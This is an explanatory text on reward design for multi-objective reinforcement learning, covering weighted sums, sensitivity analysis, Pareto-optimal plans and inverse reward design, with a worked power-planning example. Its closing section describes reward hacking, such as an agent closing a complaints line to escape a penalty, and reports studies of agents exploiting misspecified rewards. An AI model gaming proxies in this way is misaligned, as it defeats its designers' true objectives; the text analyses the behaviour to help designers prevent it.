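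The simulated grid operator has a separate carbon weight, which Lee and colleagues set at 0.01. In their sweep, the operator's emissions responded clearly only when that weight exceeded 0.1. They describe 0.01 as conservative because it avoids a significant loss of efficiency, but at that value the carbon penalty has very little effect on emissions.

### What one-at-a-time sweeps miss

The effect of one weight often depends on the others. Suppose an engineer tunes the regional planner's reward, starting from wE = 0.5 and wS = 1. The engineer first varies wE from 0 to 2. The agent picks plan A at low values, B from about 0.73 to 1.2, and C above 1.2. The engineer then resets wE to 0.5 and varies wS from 0 to 5. The agent picks A every time, so the weight on households seems to make no difference.

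Plan D appears in neither sweep, although it wins at wE = 1 and wS = 3, both within the ranges the engineer tried. When wE is 1, the agent switches from B to D once wS passes 2.4. An engineer who chose wE = 1 from the first sweep and left wS unchanged would get plan B, with 6,000 households lacking reliable supply, and could wrongly conclude from the sweeps that the household weight was irrelevant.

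Engineers tune weights one at a time because it takes far fewer training runs. Trying ten values of each of five weights takes 50 runs in separate sweeps and 100,000 in a full grid. Ju and Cheng's joint test at the end is a sensible precaution because it can expose a combination that works badly, but it can't show whether an untried combination would work better.

### Debugging and changing the objective

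Suppose a data-centre agent drops too many jobs. The engineer may have stopped training too early or entered a quantity in the wrong units, or the agent may have learned well from weights that penalise dropped jobs less than the operator would. Raising that penalty can reduce dropped jobs in all three cases. But if the cause was poor training, the engineer has changed the objective to compensate for a defect in the agent, and the higher penalty will remain after someone fixes the defect.

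In a driving example from Knox and colleagues, a car that has barely learned to steer crashes often, so a realistic penalty for collisions can teach it to stay parked. Designers can avoid this by keeping the penalty low, but the low penalty then becomes part of the final objective. Knox and colleagues propose writing down the true penalty first, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the car improves.

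They accept trial and error in two situations. Designers may tune extra rewards that only help the agent learn, provided they keep these separate from the true objective. They may also change the objective itself if watching the agent has changed their minds about what the task requires. The second change is a value judgement, but the person accountable for the data centre can't tell that from a log entry such as "raised job penalty, run 14". If that person has stated a limit, such as a maximum number of dropped jobs, an algorithm can adjust the penalty until the agent meets it, and the judgement is at least visible in the limit.

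### Rewards that fit only one way of training

Booth and colleagues tested what happens when designers tune a reward with one training set-up and then use it with another. Their task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

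The researchers trained ten agents on each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The correlation was 0.04 to 0.12 between rankings made with different discount factors. Some change is expected there because the discount factor is part of the objective. But the correlation was also only 0.11 between two learning rates, even though the learning rate affects how quickly the agent learns, not what it is supposed to achieve.

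Changing the algorithm had similar effects in a smaller test with 107 rewards. Over 30 repeat runs, one of these rewards kept agents fed for an average of about 139,000 training steps under the DDQN algorithm and about 15,000 under A2C. The gap was even wider in the first ten runs, at 232,055 steps against 107 steps, so a designer who relies on a handful of runs can badly misjudge its size. For A2C and a third algorithm, PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain one, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

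Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to design a reward for this task and choose an algorithm. The results were poor for such a simple problem:

- 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards worked. With food and water in opposite corners, 47 per cent did.
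- Among the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had overfitted. Each of the 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better, under at least one of three standard algorithms, than the one they submitted.

The most common cause of failure was rating how good each situation is and using the ratings as rewards. One participant gave 0.3 for each step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, because that is better than being both hungry and thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay by the water and drink forever. Similarly, a regional planner rewarded for each year that a clean power plant is under construction could gain by never finishing it.

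The overfitting figure is less reliable than the 53 per cent, because doing worse under any one of the three algorithms counted as overfitting. Both figures come from one artificial task with a strict time limit. But Booth and colleagues could detect the failures only because the task has a known true objective, and someone tuning a carbon penalty has none to check against.

### Checking the choices a reward implies

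A designer can find many errors in a reward before training by checking which whole runs score higher than others. Knox and colleagues did this for published driving rewards. They compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the car that crashes the higher return.

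For all nine, they also calculated how much risk the reward tolerates. Suppose a successful trip has return S, a crash has return K and staying parked has return 0. If the chance of success is p, driving and staying parked are equally good when

p × S + (1 − p) × K = 0

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of success at which the car should set off. Knox and colleagues converted this to kilometres driven per collision. Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, the car should set off even at 2,000 times the crash rate they roughly estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. The others were for ordinary driving and would be far too lenient even if the estimate for drunk teenagers had a large error.

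The same procedure works for the regional planner:

1. List pairs of runs that people rank without hesitation, including one in which the agent does nothing.
2. Calculate both returns in each pair. If the order is wrong, correct the reward before training.
3. Take a safe plan and a riskier one that earns more. Find the chance of failure at which their expected returns are equal.
4. Ask the people responsible whether they would accept that chance.

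With both weights at 1, plan D scores −3 and plan B scores 4. Suppose B relies on a single power line, and in a year when the line fails, 60,000 households lack reliable supply instead of 6,000, which lowers B's score to −50. B and D are equally good when the chance of failure is 7/54, so an agent with this reward would accept a chance of failure of up to about 13 per cent every year. If the council would accept only 1 per cent, wS has to rise from 1 to about 2.17. At 2.4 the agent would reject B even if the line never failed. Only a narrow range of weights gives the council what it wants, which suggests that it needs a penalty that rises faster for large failures rather than a constant penalty per household.

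Comparing runs can also expose a badly chosen component. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for progress, measured as the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Passengers would much rather have the second taxi, but no change of weight can make the progress reward favour it.

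*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the comparison into a single measure of how well a reward's ranking agrees with a stakeholder's. According to the paper, the result may be unreliable if people's stated preferences differ from their actual ones.

### Treating the written weights as evidence

Even a reward that passes every test may fail in a situation nobody tested. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than take it literally, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. This leaves the agent with a range of possible objectives, and it can choose a plan that is acceptable under all of them.

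In the four-plan example, suppose the agent is told that wE is 1 and initially gives equal probability to household prices of $500, $1,000, $2,000 and $4,000. The designer writes $1,000, tests the reward, sees the agent choose B and is satisfied. B is the best plan at the three lower prices, but D is the best at $4,000. If the designer valued supply at $4,000 per household, B would have been the wrong result, so the agent rules out $4,000 and gives each of the other prices a probability of one third. A more realistic version would allow for careless designers and leave $4,000 with a small probability.

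Now the agent moves to a new region with two plans:

- **Plan F** earns $120m, emits 80 kilotonnes and leaves 25,000 households without reliable supply.
- **Plan G** earns $60m, emits 50 kilotonnes and leaves 3,000 households without reliable supply.

| Price per household | Score of F | Score of G |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| $1,000 | 15 | 7 |
| $2,000 | −10 | 4 |

An agent that takes the written $1,000 literally picks F. So does an agent that averages over the three prices, because averaging a weighted sum over possible weights is the same as using the average weight. A cautious agent that compares the worst cases picks G. Its caution is reasonable here because none of the original plans left more than 6,000 households without supply, so the designer's test provides little evidence about a plan that leaves 25,000. But if the true price is $500, choosing G loses 19 points.

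The cautious choice also depends on the baseline, although the baseline doesn't affect the choice when the weights are fixed. Suppose 25,000 households in the new region already lack reliable supply, and the reward counts only improvements. F then scores 40 at every price, while G scores 21 at the lowest price and 54 at the highest, so F now has the better worst case. The written reward doesn't specify the baseline, so someone has to choose it.

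Experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest the approach can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking. The human study by Booth and colleagues gives it some independent support, because many participants wrote rewards that were right for the easy layout but wrong for the hard one. Such rewards are good evidence only about the cases the designer considered. However, the agent in the version above is uncertain only about the weights. If the designer never measured water pollution, no range of weights on profit, emissions and households will make the agent careful about it.

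More test situations narrow the range. If a second region requires a price above $1,500, only $2,000 remains. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and an algorithm infers a distribution over the true reward from all of them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) picks the next test for the designer by looking for situations where the current reward may fail. With simulated designers, this recovered better rewards than picking tests at random or picking those that looked hardest. In one useful test, a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. Real designers may be slower than simulated ones to notice or correct such failures.

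### Learning weights from comparisons

People who can't state a weight can often say which of two runs they prefer. Each answer limits the possible weights, as choosing plan D over plan B limited the weight on household supply. With enough answers, an algorithm can find weights that reproduce most of a person's choices. Different people may give answers that no single set of weights can reproduce.

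Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, sort people into groups instead of averaging their weights. Each person compares pairs of runs, judging which does better on a single value, such as fairness, and which they prefer overall. The algorithm learns one set of components for the whole society from the single-value judgements. It then uses the overall preferences to learn several sets of weights and assign each person to one of them, and trains a policy for each group.

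They judge a grouping by two measures. *Representativeness* is the average share of comparisons on which a person's group weights agree with that person. *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so a low value means those two groups are nearly duplicates.

The two panels from the previous section, which agreed on the price of carbon but not on the price of household supply, show how these measures work. Their weights, and the average of the two, give these rankings:

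| Weights | Ranking of the four plans |
|---|---|
| Business panel | A, B, D, C |
| Residents' panel | D, A, B, C |
| Average of the two | A, D, B, C |

The four plans make six pairs. The average disagrees with each panel on one pair, so its representativeness is five sixths, or 0.83. With two groups, representativeness is 1, and conciseness is one third because the panels disagree on two of the six pairs. The average scores well on representativeness even though it gets the residents' first choice wrong, because the measure counts every pair equally, including pairs that nobody would ever have to choose between.

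Separate groups are most useful when each group can have its own policy, as with an app that plans journeys for individual users. Grouping would show the regional planner which plans the panels disagree on, but the region can build only one set of power stations, so somebody would still have to choose between A and D.

The method also relies on people nearly agreeing about what each value means. If the business panel counts a household as supplied when the power is on 95 per cent of the time, and residents expect 99.9 per cent, the two sets of weights apply to different quantities. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared their algorithm with an existing one and with simpler baselines in two synthetic decision problems. These tests can show whether the algorithm recovers the groups in those problems, but not whether residents would give consistent answers about real energy plans or whether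 real communities divide neatly into a few groups.

Knox and colleagues raise the more general difficulty that nobody can confirm a learned reward is right without already knowing the true objective. The checks on whole runs and accepted risks also apply to learned weights and give at least a partial test.

### Fixed weights when the stakes rise

These methods all produce either fixed weights or a range of them. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines how fixed weights perform when an agent has to choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In the paper's model, many copies of an agent face the same situation at once. The environment rewards either completing the task or obeying the rule, and only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce.

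Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations. A single copy succeeds most often by always choosing the task, but if every copy does so, they all die out the first time the environment rewards conduct. Brennan and colleagues prove that the population grows fastest when 80 per cent of copies choose the task and 20 per cent choose conduct, even though each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time. In situations where people never reward the task action, the best share of copies choosing it is zero.

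A policy with fixed linear weights can't generally match these shares. It scores both actions and chooses the task with a probability that depends on the difference:

P(task) = 1 / (1 + exp(conduct score − task score))

If the conduct score is 5, the agent breaks the rule about 5 per cent of the time when the task score is 2, half the time when it is 5, and over 99 per cent of the time when it is 10. Brennan and colleagues prove that, with any positive weight on the task, this probability approaches 1 as the task becomes more valuable, even if people never reward breaking the rule. A weight of zero on the task prevents this, but the agent then gives up tasks that people usually want done. Even the best fixed weights fall short of the fastest growth when some situations call for a trade-off and others for an absolute rule, under conditions that allow a finite best fit.

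The growth results depend on copies sharing the same fate and on all-or-nothing reproduction, but planners for power grids aren't selected that way. The result about high stakes needs neither assumption, because it follows from a constant exchange rate, under which a large enough gain can offset any harm. Tuning may not reveal the problem, because an agent tested on tasks worth 2 will keep the rule 95 per cent of the time.

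Brennan and colleagues instead propose a policy that counts which action people reward in each situation and adjusts its choices to match. With enough experience, it converges on the best share for each action. Later training that rewards only task completion can undo this, although an agent with more experience of human judgments takes proportionally longer to change. The policy also depends on the quality of the feedback it receives, and Brennan and colleagues point out that a badly designed environment can teach undesirable behaviour just as effectively.

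## Which plans a weighted sum can select, and how the choice changes with the weights

A weighted sum can fail to select a good plan whatever the weights. For example, if the region's reward includes only profit and emissions, another plan scores higher than plan D at every weight, although plan D is Pareto-optimal.

With wS at 0, each plan's score is its profit minus wE times its emissions:

| Plan | Score | wE = 0 | wE = 0.667 | wE = 1.2 | wE = 2 |
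|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 − 100wE | 100 | 33.3 | −20 | −100 |
| B | 80 − 70wE | 80 | 33.3 | −4 | −60 |
| C | 20 − 20wE | 20 | 6.7 | −4 | −20 |
| D | 50 − 52wE | 50 | 15.3 | −12.4 | −54 |

A weight at which the best plan changes is a *switching point*. The agent switches from A to B at $667 per tonne, because 100 − 100wE equals 80 − 70wE when wE is 20/30, or 0.667. It switches from B to C at $1,200, because those plans tie when wE is 60/50, or 1.2. Plan D comes closest to being selected at 1.2, where it still scores 8.4 less than B and C.

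This happens because the first cut in emissions costs more per tonne than the second. Moving from B to D gives up $30m of profit to save 18 kilotonnes, or $1,667 per tonne. Moving from D to C gives up another $30m but saves 32 kilotonnes, or $938 per tonne. Any carbon price high enough to justify the first move also justifies the second, so an agent that leaves B chooses C rather than D.

### Supported and unsupported plans

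On a chart with emissions along the bottom and profit up the side, all outcomes with the same score lie on a straight line with slope wE. Maximising the score means moving this line up as far as possible while it still touches a plan. Plan D lies below the segment between B and C, so for any slope, at least one of the lines through B and C is higher than the line through D.

A plan is *supported* if it scores highest under some set of weights, and *unsupported* if it is Pareto-optimal but never scores highest. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) calls the supported plans the *convex hull*. In geometry, the convex hull is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around all the points. Here only the part facing high profit and low emissions matters.

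Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, gave a geometrical argument that, in general, a weighted sum reaches every part of the Pareto front only if the front bulges outward everywhere, with no dents like the one that contains D. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, made the same case for learning agents and built three test problems with known fronts to show which solutions a method misses. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls linear weights still "by far the most popular" way to combine objectives in such problems.

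In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) show that a weighted sum can miss most of the Pareto-optimal plans when the front is dented. Their agent steers a submarine to one of ten treasures. The more valuable treasures take longer to reach, so all ten are Pareto-optimal. They trained agents with eleven weightings, from all the weight on time to all the weight on treasure, and the agents found only two treasures, the nearest and the most valuable.

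Trying more weightings would not have helped. After discounting, the nearest treasure is worth 1 and has a time penalty of 1, while the most valuable is worth 18.61 and has a time penalty of 8.64. These two tie when the weight on treasure is about 0.30. The nearest treasure wins at any lower weight and the most valuable at any higher weight, so no other treasure ever wins. Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a set of undominated options instead of one score, found nine of the ten.

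The two extreme treasures alone had 97 per cent of the hypervolume of the full front, so a high hypervolume is weak evidence that a method has found the compromises in the middle. Weighted-sum PPO came first on this measure in Rachman and colleagues' supply-chain comparison.

Failing to select D is a fault only if the planner wants D. Someone who values every tonne at the same price has no reason to choose it, because at any price another plan is better. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company whose owner does want a compromise. The company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner reasonably prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. A weighted sum of the two minerals can't express this preference, because no pair of prices makes the mixed site the most valuable.

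### Drawing lots between plans

The standard reply is that an agent may choose at random. If the planner picks B with probability 0.64 and C with probability 0.36, expected emissions are 0.64 × 70 + 0.36 × 20 = 52 kilotonnes, the same as D's. Expected profit is 0.64 × 80 + 0.36 × 20 = $58.4m, $8.4m more than D's. With even odds, expected profit equals D's and expected emissions are 45 kilotonnes. On this argument, D is no longer Pareto-optimal in expected profit and emissions, so the weighted sum loses nothing by failing to select it.

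*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) generalises this result. If policies may choose actions at random, the set of achievable expected returns is convex with flat sides, so weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy. Roijers and colleagues add that the planner should mix only neighbouring plans on the hull. A lottery between A and C with expected emissions of 52 kilotonnes earns only $52m.

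However, the weights alone don't produce the right lottery. At wE = 1.2, plan B, plan C and every mixture of them score −4, so maximising the score doesn't single out the 64:36 mixture. At any other weight, B or C alone scores higher than that mixture. Somebody has to decide that 52 kilotonnes is the right level and then work out the odds.

A single draw also never delivers 52 kilotonnes. It delivers 70 or 20. Whether that matters depends on which of two quantities the planner cares about:

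- **The utility of the expected return.** The planner averages the outcomes first and then judges the average.
- **The expected utility of the return.** The planner judges each possible outcome and then averages the judgements.

Suppose the region's profit is worth its dollar value if emissions stay within 60 kilotonnes, and nothing otherwise. The lottery's average outcome is within the limit, so the first calculation values it at 58.4. The second values it at 7.2, because the lottery is worth nothing 64 per cent of the time and 20 the rest. Plan D is worth 50 under both calculations. With a linear reward the two calculations always agree, so a weighted sum ranks the plans the same way for both planners.

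The average is good enough when the outcome that matters is the sum of many separate draws. If 100 similar regions drew lots separately, their expected total emissions would be 5,200 kilotonnes, with a standard deviation of only 240. The effect on the climate depends on the total, so it makes little difference which regions drew B.

Alternating can replace the lottery when a decision recurs. If B and C were two ways of running existing power stations, the region could use B for 16 weeks in every 25 and C for the other nine. Roijers and colleagues give an example with two objectives and three actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two actions averages 1.5 on each objective, and it beats always choosing the third when the discount factor is above 0.5.

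Neither argument helps a region that can build only one set of power stations. People may also object to the lottery itself. Roijers and colleagues mention medical treatment as a case where flipping a coin may be inappropriate.

Rules other than a weighted sum can also miss unsupported policies. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a small task with random outcomes in which the desired policy is unsupported, so linear weights can't find it. A threshold rule that compared the average values of individual actions instead selected a policy with a worse average outcome.

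### How the household term makes D selectable

Plans B and C each leave 6,000 households without reliable supply, so the lottery between them does too. Plan D leaves only 1,000, so it can have the highest reward once the reward includes a penalty for such households.

At wE = 1, D wins once wS passes 2.4. Sweeping the two weights separately missed this switch. The lowest household weight at which D can win is 1.68, at wE = 1.2. At that value of wE, D's advantage of 5,000 households has to offset a deficit of 8.4, which requires a weight of 8.4 / 5 = 1.68 per thousand households.

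More generally, a plan that is better than all the others on one component will win if that component's weight is large enough. So when people keep preferring a plan that the reward can't select, the designer should ask what they like about it, because it may be something the reward leaves out.

Adding the household term merely to make D win would be a mistake. If the council likes D because it emits less than 60 kilotonnes, it can state that directly as a cap on emissions. With wE = 1 and wS = 3, the agent picks D from the original four plans, but it would choose a new plan over D if that plan had $90m of profit, 90 kilotonnes of emissions and 500 households without reliable supply.

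### Long stretches without change, then a jump

With wS at 0, raising the carbon price from $0 to $660 per tonne does not change what the region builds, but raising it from $1,190 to $1,210 replaces B with C, which cuts profit from $80m to $20m and emissions from 70 to 20 kilotonnes.

The score changes little at that point, from −3.3 to −4.2. Roijers and colleagues describe the best achievable score as a piecewise-linear function of the weights, made up of straight segments that join at the switching points. An engineer who plots only the score will see a slight bend where the region's plan changes completely.

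Near a switching point, the two plans score almost the same, so the choice between them hardly matters if the weights are exactly right. But few people could defend a weight of $1,190 over one of $1,210, and here that difference decides what happens to $60m a year. A learning agent that slightly misjudges the returns may also end up with either plan, so two training runs with identical weights can give very different results.

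Problems with a continuous range of options have no such jumps, but evenly spaced weights can still give unevenly spaced plans. Das and Dennis explain that each weight selects the point where the front has a particular slope. Suppose a region can choose any level of emissions, e, and earns 20√e million dollars. The best level is where an extra kilotonne adds exactly wE to profit, which gives e = 100/wE²:

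| wE | Emissions (kt) | Profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 44 | 133 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 |

The first increase of 0.5 in the weight removes 300 kilotonnes and the last removes 19. A designer who tried only these four weights would not see any of the options between 100 and 400 kilotonnes.

Some agents behave almost identically over a wide range of weights. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 policies, most of them to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm must press whichever of four buttons matches the colour on a display. The reward adds a bonus for a correct press and subtracts penalties for distance from the button and for muscular effort.

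Without the effort penalty, the arm succeeded every time at bonus weights from 0.5 to 100. At 0.25 it usually approached the button but failed to press it. Within the successful range, a larger bonus mainly slowed training, which took about 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100.

Selder and colleagues conclude that designers don't need to find one exact set of weights. This helps in tasks like theirs, where the bonus and the distance penalty favour the same behaviour because the arm can't press a button without reaching it. The effort penalty conflicts with reaching, and its weight mattered much more. Above an effort weight of 10, arms with three of the four effort formulas failed the task or could press only the nearest button. A profit reward and an emissions penalty conflict in the same way. Selder and colleagues also varied one weight at a time, so the safe range for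 one weight may change when the others do.

### When trained agents don't follow the weights

If an agent optimises perfectly, raising the weight on a harm never leads it to cause more of that harm. Suppose it picks plan X when the weight on carbon emissions is low. Raising the weight lowers the score of every higher-emission plan by more than it lowers X's, so none of them can overtake X. If a trained agent emits more after the weight goes up, there is a fault in training or measurement.

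*BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) found many such reversals in a simulated northern forest. Each year for 50 years, the agent plants or thins trees and chooses the share of conifers. One reward component measures carbon storage and the other measures protection of the permafrost, the frozen ground beneath the forest. Dense conifers store a lot of carbon, but their dark canopies absorb heat. The permafrost component counts warming 2.5 times as heavily as cooling, because thaw is often irreversible.

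The agents receive the weights as an input, so that one network can serve every preference. For an agent trained with a version of PPO, the average results over 100 test runs per weighting were these:

| Weight on carbon | Weight on permafrost | Carbon return | Permafrost return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
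| 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.1 | −1.5 |

The agent stored the most carbon at a carbon weight of 0 and the least at a weight of 1. Its behaviour at a weight of 0.6 would have scored higher at each of the other five settings than its actual behaviour there. At a weight of 0.2, for example, the behaviour from 0.6 scores 0.2 × 8.4 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 5.04, while the agent's actual behaviour scores 3.44.

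Dsouza and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the permafrost signal. Tree growth shows up in the reward within a year, while thaw depends on snow, shade and sunlight, and its effects are delayed and noisy. Putting both components on the same yearly scale, from −1 to 1, didn't solve the problem.

Results were much better with a training method that skipped some sites, mostly southern ones where the ground was likely to warm whatever the agent did. As the weight on carbon rose from 0 to 1, the carbon return rose steadily from 2.5 to 10.0, while the permafrost return stayed between 7.3 and 8.1. The remaining reversals were small enough to be noise. Much of the erratic response in the table therefore came from the training method rather than the trade-off between carbon and permafrost. Dsouza and colleagues trained only one agent per method in this setting, so the size of the improvement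 is uncertain.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) measures how conflict between objectives can make training fail. On standard control tasks, the change to the network that would improve one objective worked against another in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps. Adding the objectives together before each update cancelled 60 to 65 per cent of the learning signal. Networks that take the weights as an input also tended to settle on one safe, average behaviour regardless of the weights.

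Their method processes each objective separately, applies the weights at the end of the update, and penalises the network for behaving too similarly under different weights. It produced broader sets of trade-offs than earlier methods, although it still uses a weighted sum. An agent that never produces a certain compromise may therefore need better training rather than a different reward.

In Shah and Jeewa's second task, where the agent collects three kinds of object, 64 weightings produced only 12 distinct solutions by one of their counts and 14 by another. Some of the repeats may come from weightings that lie between the same switching points, and others from training failures. Nobody knows the true front for that task, so the experiment can't distinguish the two causes.

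### Outcomes that have no weight

Changing a weight can also affect outcomes that the reward doesn't measure. With wS at 0, raising wE past 0.667 switches the region from plan A to plan B and increases the number of households without reliable supply from 4,000 to 6,000.

Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in JUSTICE, a simulator that links the world economy to the climate. Twelve agents, each representing a large region, decide every year from 2015 to 2300 what share of their emissions to cut and what share of their output to invest.

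All twelve receive the same two-part reward. One part is world economic output minus climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions. The other is 1 divided by the rise in global temperature since pre-industrial times, so a small change in temperature counts about four times as much at 1.5°C as at 3°C. Biswas and colleagues normalised both parts, trained agents on 100 weightings, and kept the 22 policies that no other policy beat. From these, they compared one that favours the economy, one that favours the climate, and a compromise.

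The reward has no term for fairness between regions, but the three policies differed in how evenly they spread emissions. Emissions inequality, measured by the Gini index, was lowest on average under the compromise policy. Biswas and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the climate policy may restrict developing countries that still need to grow, while the economic policy probably lets rich, high-emitting countries emit more.

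Someone who gives temperature more weight than the compromise does may therefore make emissions more unequal without noticing, because the reward does not measure inequality. Raising a component's weight is guaranteed not to worsen that component, but it can worsen other outcomes.

The result doesn't show that the compromise is fair. The index counts each region once, whatever its population, and equal emissions may be unfair to regions that are still poor. Biswas and colleagues say that a fair policy needs its own equity objective, based on each region's damage and costs. They also list the linear weighting as a limitation, but they knew of no other suitable algorithm for their set-up.

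RICE50+, the older model used for comparison, maximises a single measure of welfare and gives one answer. That answer falls near the middle of the JUSTICE front, and the compromise policy is slightly better than it on both temperature and output. With 22 policies to compare, a negotiator can at least see how much output a lower temperature would cost.

### A sensitivity analysis that people can use

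A useful analysis shows which plan wins under which weights, and what each plan would do. For the regional planner it could go like this:

1. **Choose ranges that cover the real disagreement.** Published carbon prices alone run from about $50 to more than $1,200 per tonne.

2. **Vary the weights together.** The table gives the best plan for 24 combinations.

| | wS = 0 | wS = 1 | wS = 2 | wS = 4 | wS = 6 | wS = 10 |
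|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wE = 0.5 | A | A | A | A | A | D |
| wE = 0.75 | B | B | A | A | D | D |
| wE = 1 | B | B | B | D | D | D |
| wE = 1.5 | C | C | C | D | D | D |

3. **Calculate the switching points.** A grid can step over a plan. In the column for wS = 2, the best plan goes from A to B to C. Setting the scores equal shows that D also wins there, but only for wE between 1.11 and 1.25, which falls between two rows.

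4. **Save the total for every component, as well as the score.** With these totals, an engineer can calculate how any trained policy would score under any other weights without running it again. If a policy trained for different weights does better than the one trained for the weights in question, the agent needs more or better training. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much of the variation is chance.

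5. **Report the outcomes in physical units, including those with no weight.** A permafrost return of 7.8 means little to a forester, and a score of −9.8 means little to a council.

Listing every plan is impossible in larger problems. Roijers and colleagues survey algorithms that instead compute a set of policies containing a best one for every possible weighting. This takes more computing than finding a single policy, but the planner has to do it only once. In their example, a public transport system pays for pollution credits, and when the price of credits changes, the operator can pick another policy from the set without planning again.

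They also argue that people find it easier to choose between real alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs. For a council that has settled on $2,000 per household (wS = 2) but not on a carbon price, the report could be a single table:

| Carbon price per tonne | Best plan | Profit | Emissions | Households without reliable supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $800 | A | $100m | 100 kt | 4,000 |
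| $800 to $1,111 | B | $80m | 70 kt | 6,000 |
| $1,111 to $1,250 | D | $50m | 52 kt | 1,000 |
| Above $1,250 | C | $20m | 20 kt | 6,000 |

A council that can't decide between $1,000 and $1,200 per tonne can compare plans B and D directly, without settling the price. It can ask whether $30m a year is worth more to the region than reliable supply for 5,000 households and 18 fewer kilotonnes of carbon dioxide.

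## Proxy penalties and wrong weights under strong optimisation

Most penalties are *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for what the designer cares about. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective. The risk grows as agents get better at optimising, because stronger agents find high-scoring plans that the designer never considered.

### Four faults in the regional reward

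Suppose the region's true objective is profit minus $1,000 for each tonne of CO2 and $4,000 for each household without reliable supply. Plan D is then the best of the four at −6, followed by B at −14, A at −16 and C at −24. Each fault in the table leads the agent to choose a worse plan than D.

| Fault | Example | Winning plan | Its score in the reward | Its true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing penalty | No term for households | B | 10 | −14 |
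| Misweighting | $1,000 per household instead of $4,000 | B | 4 | −14 |
| Wrong measure | Complaints in place of households | B, with the complaints line closed | 9 | −15 |
| Narrow scope | Only emissions inside the region | A | 34 | −16 |

In the third row, the agent can close the complaints line for $1m a year, which removes the whole penalty without restoring anyone's power. Complaints look like a good measure because every household without reliable supply normally complains once. In the fourth row, half of plan A's emissions come from electricity that the region imports, and the reward doesn't count them.

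Misweighting can come from a mistaken judgment about values or from a scale error.

### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of such faults. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on each, and scored the agents by the true objective. They made the agents stronger mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

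| Environment | Fault in the reward | Type | True objective as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No drop |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Mean speed in place of commute time | Wrong measure | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Narrow scope | Sudden drop |
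| Pandemic | Penalty for illness too small | Misweighting | No drop |
| Pandemic | No penalty for political cost | Missing penalty | Sudden drop |
| Atari game | Smooth movement counts too little | Misweighting | No drop |
| Atari game | Survival without shooting in place of points | Wrong measure | No drop |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Wrong measure | Drop |

Pan and colleagues class both missing penalties and wrong measures as "ontological" faults. They report that the true objective fell in one of four cases of misweighting, three of four ontological cases and the only case of narrow scope. In four of these five cases, it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

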